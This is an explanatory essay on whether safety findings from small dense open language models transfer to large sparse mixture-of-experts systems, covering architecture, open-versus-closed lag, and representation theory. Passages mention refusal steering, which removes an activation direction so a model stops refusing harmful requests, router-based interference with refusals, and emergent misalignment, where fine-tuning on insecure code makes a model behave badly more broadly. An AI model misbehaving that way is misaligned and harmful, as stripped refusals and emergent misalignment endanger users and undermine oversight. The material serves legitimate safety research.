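# How far safety research on small dense open models applies to large sparse frontier systems

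## Dense models, sparse models and what it means for a finding to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, or weights. A dense model uses every parameter in every layer for every token. In a sparse model, also called a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, part of each layer consists of many parallel sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them run for any one token. Much research on how language models represent things, and on how to monitor and correct them, uses small dense models with public weights, which a university group can afford to run. Many of the largest systems, however, are sparse.

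Suppose a researcher trains a probe on Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters that Alibaba has released openly. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to flag requests about, for example, building a weapon. It works well. A laboratory with a sparse system of a trillion parameters now wants to rely on this result to flag such requests before its system starts responding.

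The laboratory cannot copy the probe directly. A linear probe is a list of numbers, one for each entry of the activation vector it reads, and the length of that vector differs between models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a length of 2,880, while DeepSeek (2024) reports 7,168 for DeepSeek-V3. Even equal lengths would not help much, because training does not give the 300th entry, for example, the same meaning in every model. Anything that transfers must therefore be more general than the probe itself. Following a single token through a dense layer and a sparse one helps show what that could be and where sparsity might interfere.

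### One token, two layers

In either kind of model the token enters a layer as a vector, $x$. The attention sublayer gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector. Then comes the feed-forward network. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a comparison of sparse and dense models under random sampling, gives its standard form, which *Reliability Under Randomness* sets beside the MoE version:

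$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer one, with one value per neuron, ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. Recent models mostly use a variant called SwiGLU, which has three matrices instead of two, and this affects the parameter counts below. A dense model applies the same matrices to every token.

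An MoE layer leaves attention alone and replaces the feed-forward network with $n$ of them, the experts $E_0, \dots, E_{n-1}$, plus a router, which is usually just one small matrix $W_g$. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, is the plainest example. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, write its layer as

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} G(x)_i \, E_i(x), \qquad G(x) = \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(x W_g))$$

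The product $xW_g$ gives one score per expert. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity, and the softmax turns the kept scores into positive weights that sum to one. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and $k = 2$. If the two highest scores for a token were 2.0 and 1.0, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output would be the sum of those two experts' outputs, multiplied by their weights, and the other six experts would not run. The model adds this output to the token's vector, and the next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts.

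Two consequences follow from the formula alone. First, a token can take an enormous number of paths through the experts. Eight experts make 28 pairs, so Mixtral's 32 layers allow about $2 \times 10^{46}$ paths, and a single layer that selects 8 experts out of 128 allows 1.4 trillion sets. Second, the choice of experts can change abruptly. A tiny change to $x$ moves a dense layer's output only a little, but in an MoE layer it can swap the second-placed expert for the third, which makes the output jump. Researchers who edit a sparse model's activations have to account for these jumps.

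Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialised by subject and mostly did not find them. The routers distributed tokens from physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles in nearly the same way. The patterns the researchers did see were closer to syntax. Indentation in code went to the same experts, and at layer 15 neighbouring tokens shared an expert 62 to 67% of the time, compared with 46% expected by chance.

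### Shared experts and load balancing

With a few large experts, each tends to relearn the same common skills, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. DeepSeek's design uses many small experts and adds a shared expert, which runs for every token and can hold what all tokens need. For a feed-forward input $u$, the layer computes

$$h' = u + \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \mathrm{FFN}^{(s)}_i(u) + \sum_{i=1}^{N_r} g_i \, \mathrm{FFN}^{(r)}_i(u)$$

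where the first sum runs over the shared experts and the second over the routed ones. DeepSeek-V3 has $N_s = 1$ and $N_r = 256$, and for any token only eight of the weights $g_i$ differ from zero. Its first three layers are ordinary dense ones. So even a very sparse model has parts that every token passes through, and a finding from a dense model may have an easier time there. Not every sparse model has a shared expert, though. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding one to a scaled-down copy of Qwen's sparse architecture: it brought no measurable gain in quality and hurt inference performance.

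Routers also have to be trained to spread tokens across experts, a problem dense models don't have. Otherwise, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, which is called routing collapse. The other experts then learn little, and because experts usually sit on different chips, some chips are idle while others are overloaded. The usual remedy is an extra training penalty. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) defines it as the sum of $f_i p_i$ over all experts, where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $p_i$ is the average probability the router gave that expert. Training can lower this sum by reducing the probability of the busiest experts, which evens out the load.

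If engineers enforce the balance too strictly, tokens from a single domain are spread over all the experts, which then have less chance to specialise. DeepSeek-V3 therefore relies mainly on a bias $b_i$ for each expert, which the router uses to select experts but not to weight their outputs. After every training step, the bias goes down by a fixed amount if the expert was overloaded and up if it was underloaded. DeepSeek compared 16-billion-parameter models trained under the two schemes and found that the experts were more specialised with the bias. *Function Over Form* (2026) tests further variants, including a penalty computed over the whole training batch and another that pushes the experts' router vectors apart.

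This matters for transfer because how specialised the experts are depends partly on an engineering choice, which is sometimes made for mundane reasons. Mellum 2's developers kept the older penalty because existing inference software supported that penalty, even though trials slightly favoured the bias method. A result about experts in one sparse model can therefore fail to hold in another sparse model, let alone in a dense one.

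### Routing ratio and active parameters

The routing ratio is the number of experts selected per token divided by the number available in the layer, so a lower ratio means a sparser model. The ratio is 0.25 for Mixtral (2 of 8 experts) and about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128). The table also lists total parameters (all the weights) and active parameters (those used for one token). The Qwen figures come from Qwen's model card for the updated version of the model.

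| Model | Routed experts selected / available | Routing ratio | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 / 8 | 0.25 | 47B | 13B | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 0.063 | 30.5B | 3.3B | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 / 256, plus 1 shared | 0.031 | 671B | 37B | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 / 128 | 0.031 | 116.8B | 5.1B | 4.4% |

The active share is higher than the routing ratio in every row, because the ratio covers only the routed experts while every token also uses the attention weights and some others. Mixtral's published dimensions make this easy to check. One expert has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, which is 176 million weights. Eight experts in each of 32 layers come to 45.1 billion, and the two that run in each layer come to 11.3 billion. Attention and the vocabulary tables add about 1.6 billion to both figures. That gives 46.7 and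 12.9 billion, which round to the official 47 and 13. (It also explains why "8x7B" does not mean 56 billion: the experts are separate, but there is only one set of attention weights.)

DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b have the same routing ratio but different active shares, because the active share also counts weights outside the routed experts. In gpt-oss-120b, 4/128 of the 114.7 billion feed-forward weights is 3.6 billion, and attention and the output vocabulary table account for the other 1.5 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has a shared expert and three dense layers in addition to its attention weights. Active parameters track the computing cost of a token, while the routing ratio describes how narrowly the model divides its feed-forward work. Claims about the effects of sparsity usually concern the routing ratio.

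### What interpretability researchers look at

The residual stream is the vector that each token carries through the layers. Every sublayer reads from it and adds to it. In the notation of *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), the stream after layer $l$ is $r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$. In a standard MoE model, a handful of experts produce the last term instead of one network, but every token still has a residual stream in the same place.

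In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A thousand-dimensional space can hold only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and networks seem to use these to store concepts. The drawback is that single neurons become polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one.

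A probe gets around this by learning which combination of entries marks a concept. It needs labelled examples, and a good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In a sparse model, a probe on the residual stream gets a reading for every token, while a probe on the neurons inside an expert gets readings only for tokens the router sent to that expert, so Herbst and colleagues restricted their probing data to those tokens.

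A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change what the model does. One common way to compute one is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts, such as formal and casual ones, and take the difference between the averages.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to represent a model's activations as a few active features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Covering a whole model takes a lot of compute because every layer needs its own SAE. "Sparse" here refers to the few active features, not to experts.

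### Sparsity and everything else that differs

Sparsity is one of several differences between Qwen3-8B and a frontier system. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek (2026) released as a preview, differs from Qwen3-8B in all the main ways.

It is bigger, with 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active. It has also been trained to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models this way in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained one model to imitate them all. Such training changes the text that a monitor reads. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on an average problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. A probe fitted to short chat replies has not been trained on anything like this.

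Attention differs as well. In full attention, each token can draw on every earlier token. DeepSeek-V4's layers compress the earlier tokens into fewer entries, and some layers then select only a subset of those entries. The gpt-oss models alternate between layers with full attention and layers that cover a window of 128 tokens. Sparse attention is separate from sparse experts, and a dense model can have it too.

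The residual stream has changed its shape. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several parallel streams for each token, stacked as the rows of a matrix $S$, and a layer $F$ updates them to

$$S_{\text{new}} = M S + w \, F(v S)$$

Here the row of weights $v$ mixes the streams into the single vector that the layer reads, the column $w$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and the square matrix $M$ mixes the streams with one another. The entries of $M$ are non-negative and each row and column sums to one, which keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal across many layers. The researcher with the probe must now choose whether to read one stream, all of them, or the mixture that the next layer receives, a choice that did not arise with Qwen3-8B.

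The weights can also differ in precision. DeepSeek-V4 stores its routed experts' weights in a 4-bit format and gpt-oss uses 4.25 bits per weight, both much coarser than the 16-bit weights common in research.

Suppose the probing recipe catches 95% of weapon requests in Qwen3-8B and 80% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cause might be sparsity, scale, reasoning training, attention, the streams or the rounding, or two of them together. Completely separating the effects of six two-way differences would take $2^6 = 64$ models, and nobody is going to train that many frontier models for this purpose. A reassuring result, such as 95% on both models, would be no easier to interpret, because sparsity could have lowered the score and scale raised it again.

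Some of these differences are easy to isolate. Qwen distributes the same sparse model with 8-bit weights, so anyone can test the effect of precision alone. It also publishes base models alongside the finished ones, so researchers can isolate the effect of post-training as a whole, though not of the reinforcement learning within it. Its dense models come in six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which allows tests of scale. Sparsity is harder to isolate because developers seldom change it by itself. Qwen3-Next, the successor to Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 512 experts instead of 128, but it also replaces three quarters of the standard attention layers with another type, as *Alibaba's New Model Uses Hybrid Attention Layers and a Sparse MoE Architecture* reports.

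Even a carefully matched dense model can't match a sparse one on both total and active parameters, because the two numbers are equal in a dense model and differ in a sparse one. Qwen3-32B is close to Qwen3-30B-A3B in total size but uses roughly ten times as many parameters per token. Herbst and colleagues face the same problem with the OLMo family, where they compare a 7-billion-parameter dense model with a sparse one that has 7 billion parameters in total and 1 billion active. DeepSeek used a cleaner design to test its bias method. It trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changed only the balancing scheme, and repeated the comparison at a second scale. This design requires training every model from scratch.

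### Four things that may transfer

Even with a perfectly matched pair of models, "the finding transfers" could mean several things. Trott (2025) asks in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* what it would take for two models to have the "same" circuit. He proposes five kinds of correspondence: the parts could do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit in the same position, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. For the wider range of safety findings, it is more useful to ask whether the phenomenon, the method, the mechanism or the size of the effect transfers.

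A phenomenon transfers when the same thing happens in the second model. Trott's own test case is a type of attention head that attends to the preceding token. He followed it through training in nine random initialisations of each of four Pythia models, which are small dense research models of 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about a thousand training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. For the probe, this kind of transfer would mean that the larger system's activations also separate weapon requests from the rest.

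A method transfers if the same procedure works when repeated on a new model. For example, researchers might collect labelled requests, record the new model's activations, fit a linear classifier to them and test whether it works on that model. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) applied a refusal-steering method from dense models to three open MoE models and found that it still worked, although the signal was spread unevenly over the architecture.

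That last detail is about mechanism, meaning which parts of the model produce a behaviour and how. We can infer little about it from the fact that a method works. In the dense model, a single feed-forward network might recognise every weapon request. In the sparse one, chemistry and firearms questions might go to different experts that happen to write a similar direction into the residual stream. A probe on the stream would perform equally well in both models. Mechanisms can vary even between closely related models. Trott found that the position of the attention heads he studied shifted between initialisations, and shifted more between sizes, in models with the same basic design and training data.

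The measured size of an effect is probably the least safe result to carry over from a small model to a large one. In Trott's larger models the heads appeared earlier and reached a higher peak of attention to the preceding token, so a number measured at 14 million parameters would have been wrong at 410 million. If an alarm has a false-alarm rate of 1% on the small model and 3% on the large one, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 30,000 false alarms a day instead of the 10,000 it had planned for.

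The laboratory in the opening case needs the method to work on its own system, and it has to measure the error rates there. It doesn't need the mechanism to be the same, at least until the alarm starts missing things and someone has to find out why.

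## What the release and publication record shows about the lag

The published record shows how often anyone has tried a method on systems like a frontier laboratory's, but only the laboratory can measure whether the method works on its own system. For each method, the lag is the time from when researchers first showed it on a dense model to when someone repeated it on a sparse one. This lag is a problem only if frontier systems are sparse, and the public evidence for that varies by company.

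### What developers have disclosed

Google is the clearest case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) state that the newer models are based on Gemini 3 Pro and refer readers to its card for the architecture. The official statement therefore covers at least three models.

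But Google's card doesn't give Gemini's total parameters, active parameters or number of experts, so readers can't work out its routing ratio. Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts for each token and gpt-oss-120b uses one in 32, yet both count as sparse. If a finding holds at one of these ratios but not the other, readers can't use the card to predict whether it will hold for Gemini.

Outsiders have tried to guess the rest. TechTalks' *A few interesting observations on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) argues that Gemini 3 Flash probably has a trillion parameters and extreme sparsity. Google has confirmed that the model is sparse, but the trillion figure is a guess from benchmark results and leaked details, and the article warns that it is speculative. The News International's *How Google Gemini 4 Argon transforms enterprise AI* describes Google's newer flagship as a large sparse mixture of experts.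 This is plausible given Gemini 3, but the description comes from the newspaper, not from Google.

Marbut and colleagues write that most leading models, open and closed, use MoE layers, citing papers on GPT-4 and Claude. They work at neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so for those companies' closed models this is weaker evidence than a developer's own statement. OpenAI has confirmed that its open gpt-oss models use MoE layers, which makes a sparse GPT-5.5 more likely but doesn't establish it. The premise that frontier systems are sparse therefore has firm support for Gemini 3 and is probable for the rest.

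### Open sparse models since Mixtral

Outside researchers couldn't train a probe on Gemini even if they knew its exact dimensions, because they don't have its activations. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 137 papers that used closed models. The work with those models consisted almost entirely of prompting them and studying their replies. Independent work on the internals of sparse models therefore depends on open releases, which go back almost three years.

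| Date | Open sparse model | Developer | Total / active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | 47B / 13B |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671B / 37B |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B (updated version) | Alibaba | 235B / 22B |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, with a smaller 20b version | OpenAI | 117B / 5.1B |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Google | 25B / 3.8B |
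| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | DeepSeek | 1.6T / 49B |

The table includes only models whose sparsity and size are well documented, but other large open models came out in the same period. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April and Kimi K3 on 16 July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. He doesn't give its architecture, but a model of that size is very probably sparse, since running every parameter for every token would be extremely expensive. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

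### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are useful stand-ins for frontier systems only if they are not too far behind in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. That gap is slightly wider than its previous estimate of three months, or 7 points, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates to October 2025.

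Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that level five months earlier, in November 2025, with a score of 153.5. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap. The 8 points also don't convert neatly to four months. Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, which is about twice Epoch's four-month estimate.

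A second analysis, *How far behind are open models*, published on the forum LessWrong, supports a longer gap. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such measurements, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

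The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some open developers train on public test questions or very similar material. If so, the lag measured on private benchmarks is the better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work. But that figure may be too high, because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to access open Chinese models while keeping the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. Four to ten months seems a fair range for the overall lag.

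### How long methods took to reach sparse models

The methods in the next table have a reasonably clear starting date on dense models. In k-sparse probing, a researcher trains a probe on only $k$ neurons to see how few are enough to recognise a concept. Refusal steering removes a direction from a model's activations so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code.

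| Method or finding | On dense models | On open sparse models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing | 2023 | April 2026 | about 3 years |
| Refusal steering with a vector | June 2024 | June 2026 | 2 years |
| Changing refusals by any internal method | June 2024 | 2025 | 7 to 18 months |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | late 2025 | under a year |

The sparse-model dates for the first two methods come from papers by Herbst and colleagues and by Marbut and colleagues. The date for emergent misalignment comes from *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, which covers gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral and notes that earlier work had mainly used dense models. All the gaps are upper limits, because an overlooked earlier sparse-model study would shorten a gap and no sparse-model study could lengthen one.

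In the two rows on refusal, the lag depends heavily on what counts as the same method. Marbut and colleagues subtracted a refusal vector from the residual stream of three sparse models two years after this was done in dense ones. But they also cite work from 2025, by Lai and colleagues and by Dahlke and colleagues, that studied refusal through the router. Researchers can find experts that run more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones, then force the model to use them or prevent it from doing so. This experiment is impossible on dense models, which have no router. Laboratories therefore had some evidence well before June 2026 about whether anyone could interfere with refusals inside a sparse model.

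Probing has a similar history. Jiang and colleagues examined Mixtral's routing in the paper that introduced the model, so in that sense there was no lag. Herbst and colleagues list several later studies of what experts specialise in, along with 2025 work by Chaudhari and colleagues on superposition in toy sparse models. Studies that made the same measurement on both kinds of model came late. Routing studies can show where a sparse model sends its tokens, but dense models have no routing to compare, so these studies can't show whether a dense-model finding carries over.

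The table doesn't show whether the lag is shrinking, even though its gaps fall from three years to two to less than one. A method from 2023 has had time to build up a three-year gap, but a finding from February 2025 could have a gap of at most about 20 months by October 2026, and it wouldn't be in the table at all if nobody had yet tried it on a sparse model. Recent gaps would therefore look short even if researchers had not sped up. The table also covers only three methods, chosen because their dates were easy to establish. To detect a trend, someone would have to list all the notable findings from each year and count how many were tried on a sparse model within, say, twelve months.

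A shortage of sparse models explains little of the delay. Mixtral was released six months before refusal steering appeared, and DeepSeek-V3 was also out by the time of the first work on emergent misalignment. Only the delay for k-sparse probing began before Mixtral's release, and by less than a year. The capability gap of four to ten months is also too short to account for delays of two or three years.

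### Which models researchers use

In the CSET study, which gives a wider view of model choice, Miller and colleagues picked eight families of open models and took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned each family in the title or abstract. They kept only the papers whose methods required access to the weights, which left 258 from 2019 to 2024, including a few duplicates. About 67% of these papers fine-tuned a model, and 27%, or roughly 70, examined a model's internals.

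GPT-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3, all dense models, account for 157 of the 258 papers, or 61%. GPT-2 alone accounts for 49, although it was released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Most of the models in the study have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Nearly 90% of the papers had at least one academic author.

This is consistent with a field that works on small dense models, but the study can't show how strongly the field prefers them. It is better evidence of what researchers do with weights. Miller and colleagues chose the model families in advance, by downloads and by appearances on a public leaderboard, and did not include DeepSeek's models or gpt-oss. They also ranked papers by citations, which favours older papers and so older models. The sample covers research of every kind, not just safety, and ends in 2024, before most of the models in the release table existed.

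The studies of sparse models point to a second lag, in model size. Marbut and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, a research model with 7 billion parameters. The emergent misalignment study used Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of OLMoE. Mixtral, the largest model in either study, came out a year before DeepSeek-V3 and has about a fourteenth as many parameters.

On Epoch's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Marbut and colleagues used the smaller version in work published in June 2026. The strongest model they tested was therefore probably at least 16 months behind the closed frontier, although the best open models were only four to ten months behind. Researchers have begun to move from dense models to sparse ones, but mostly to other small models, so a laboratory applying their results to a frontier system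 still has to allow for the difference in scale.

### Why researchers stay with dense models

One likely reason is memory. A sparse model saves computation on each token, but the router may pick any expert for the next one, so all the experts have to be available. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the sparse version of Gemma 4 runs about 3.8 billion parameters per token, but the user has to store 25.2 billion. A research group thus needs the memory for a 25-billion-parameter model to get the computing speed of one with about 4 billion. A group short of memory is better off with a dense model. Miller and colleagues note that models with 7 to 70 billion parameters can usually run on one graphics processor or a small cluster, which makes them attractive to researchers with little computing power.

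Memory requirements explain the lag in size much better than the lag in architecture. They largely explain why there is little work on DeepSeek-V3, whose weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. But they don't explain why researchers would avoid sparse models altogether, since Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4's sparse version all fall within the 7-to-70-billion-parameter range that researchers already use.

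Software might be another obstacle, depending on where in the model a method works. Marbut and colleagues made only minor changes to run the original refusal-steering code, which reads and edits only the residual stream, on their sparse models. They had to build more to work with individual experts. The router selects some experts too rarely to provide enough data for a reliable vector, so the team made the model run each expert in turn by adding a large number to its router score.

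Studying individual experts also takes more work. Herbst and colleagues probed every layer of their dense models, and every expert in every layer of their sparse ones. In Mixtral that means 256 networks, compared with 32 in a dense model with the same number of layers. When a router selects 8 of 128 experts, an average expert receives one token in sixteen, so collecting a given number of examples per expert takes sixteen times as much text. Sparse autoencoders, which Bricken and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, require a lot of compute even on dense models. Training a separate one for every expert would require far more, though a researcher can avoid this by training on the residual stream. Poor tool support therefore plausibly explains the delay in expert-level work, but it is a weak explanation for the two-year delay in refusal steering.

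A more respectable reason for researchers to stay with dense models is that it makes results easier to compare. Someone who has improved a probing method wants to show that it beats the old one, and the old results are for GPT-2 or Llama. If they also switched to a sparse model, a better score might come from the method or from the model. The usual solution is to test on both models, which works best when the two are otherwise alike, but for a long time few such pairs existed.

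Gemma 4 improves matters by including both dense and sparse models in one family. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) presents these models, which range from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Raschka points out that the sparse version keeps the same pattern of attention layers as the dense 31-billion version, with five layers that cover a limited window of text for each one that covers all of it. The two also perform similarly. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the sparse model scores 82.6 and the dense one 85.2. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, they score 82.3 and 84.3 respectively.

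Habit is the hardest explanation to test, because it would produce much the same behaviour as the others. The 49 papers on GPT-2 might reflect habit, a wish to compare with earlier work, or the citations that papers from 2019 and 2020 have had time to collect. Gemma 4 should help to separate the explanations, because its sparse version takes less memory than its dense 31-billion-parameter version. If researchers who could run either model still choose the dense one for work on the residual stream, where the tools need little changing, memory won't be the reason and habit will look much more likely.

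## What theory and toy models predict about sparse networks

Few studies have compared dense and sparse models directly, so expectations about whether findings transfer rest partly on theory. If all large models come to represent the world in similar ways, architecture matters little and findings should carry over. But if a router changes how a model stores concepts, findings about the neurons of dense models may not hold in sparse ones.

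### The convergence hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training data and purpose. Their main reason is that fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so broad training narrows the range of representations a model can learn. They also expect bigger models to be better at finding the best representation and to have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. None of this depends on how the feed-forward layers work, so a large sparse model should learn representations close to those of a large dense one.

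Testing this requires a way to compare vectors whose entries don't correspond. The usual solution is to compare the relations between inputs instead. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions, ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score for an item is the share of neighbours the two models have in common:

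$$m = \frac{1}{k}\,|S_A \cap S_B|$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two sets of neighbours and $k = 10$. If a photograph of a dog and its caption share three neighbours, the score is 0.3.

Averaged over all items, the scores rose with the language model's ability but reached only 0.16. Chance would give about 10/1,023, or 0.01, for a single pair of layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum of 1 is noise or real disagreement. The hypothesis has hardly been tested on sparse models, because their main test used only dense language models and Mixtral, which is sparse, appears only in a side comparison between alignment and benchmark results.

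Part of the apparent convergence comes from model size, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found. They examined several measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes in the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near or far:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one input's activation vector in one of the two models, after subtracting the average, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Unrelated models get a higher CKA by chance as the number of entries in each vector grows relative to the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that ratio is 2.8 for gpt-oss and 7 for DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek-V3 would tend to look more similar to other models. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best match among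 all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling one model's inputs, so that the vector for a dog might be paired with the vector for a bridge. They repeated this many times and treated the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero. A raw score of 0.8 with a shuffled threshold of 0.7 becomes (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 0.33. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in how far apart they are. This finding may not be final, since *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites four studies that apply different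 criteria to the same models and reach conflicting conclusions.

This narrower kind of convergence still helps a laboratory that wants to reuse a probing method. If both models place weapon requests near one another, a classifier could use that grouping in both, although having the same neighbours doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can separate weapon requests from other requests.

### Similar geometry, different components

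Even a perfect similarity score leaves open which components do the work. Let the columns of $H$ be a layer's activations, so that $H^\top H$ contains the similarity of every pair of inputs. Rotating the activations with a matrix $R$ gives

$$(RH)^\top (RH) = H^\top R^\top R H = H^\top H$$

After the rotation, the similarities are unchanged, but each neuron responds to a different mixture of concepts. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the output doesn't change either. Sparse models introduce another ambiguity, because one dense network and several different sets of experts could all add the same vector to the residual stream.

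Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a stronger result, that a network with two linear layers can perform its task perfectly with almost any internal representation. In one of their examples, the activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the task. Two networks with the same representations can also use them differently. But networks that have to withstand noise in their weights must use representations that reflect the task, which gives some reason to expect representations to converge in practice.

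By contrast, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that strong representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The two results are compatible if the guarantee concerns the information available in a representation and Braun and colleagues' result concerns how the network uses it. Similar representations therefore support transferring probes, which only read information, more strongly than they support transferring steering or mechanistic explanations.

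Two experiments on language models fit this distinction, though neither is strong evidence for it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 dense models on 800 reasoning problems. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. This suggests that models process a question similarly but compute their answers differently. However, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained ones scored 0.612, so a high CKA here is little evidence of what the models learned.

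In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained a network to translate activations between small models. For three pairs, the translated vector identified the right question out of 20 between 45 and 50% of the time, against 5% by chance. Inserting the vector into the second model as it ran had a detectable effect on the output in only one pair, in 7 of 30 trials.

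Similarity scores can also be misleadingly low. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA depends both on which concepts a network has and on how it packs them into neurons. If two networks pack the same $n$ concepts into $m$ neurons in unrelated random ways, their expected CKA is about $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. With 1,000 concepts and 100 neurons, it would be around 0.1, even though the networks share every concept. A low score between a dense and a sparse model might therefore only show that they pack concepts differently, and there is some reason to think they do.

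### Five concepts in two neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies packing in a tiny dense network that compresses a list of concepts into fewer neurons and then tries to recover the list:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The entry $x_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents it. When there are only two neurons for five equally important concepts that rarely appear, the five directions can form a regular pentagon.

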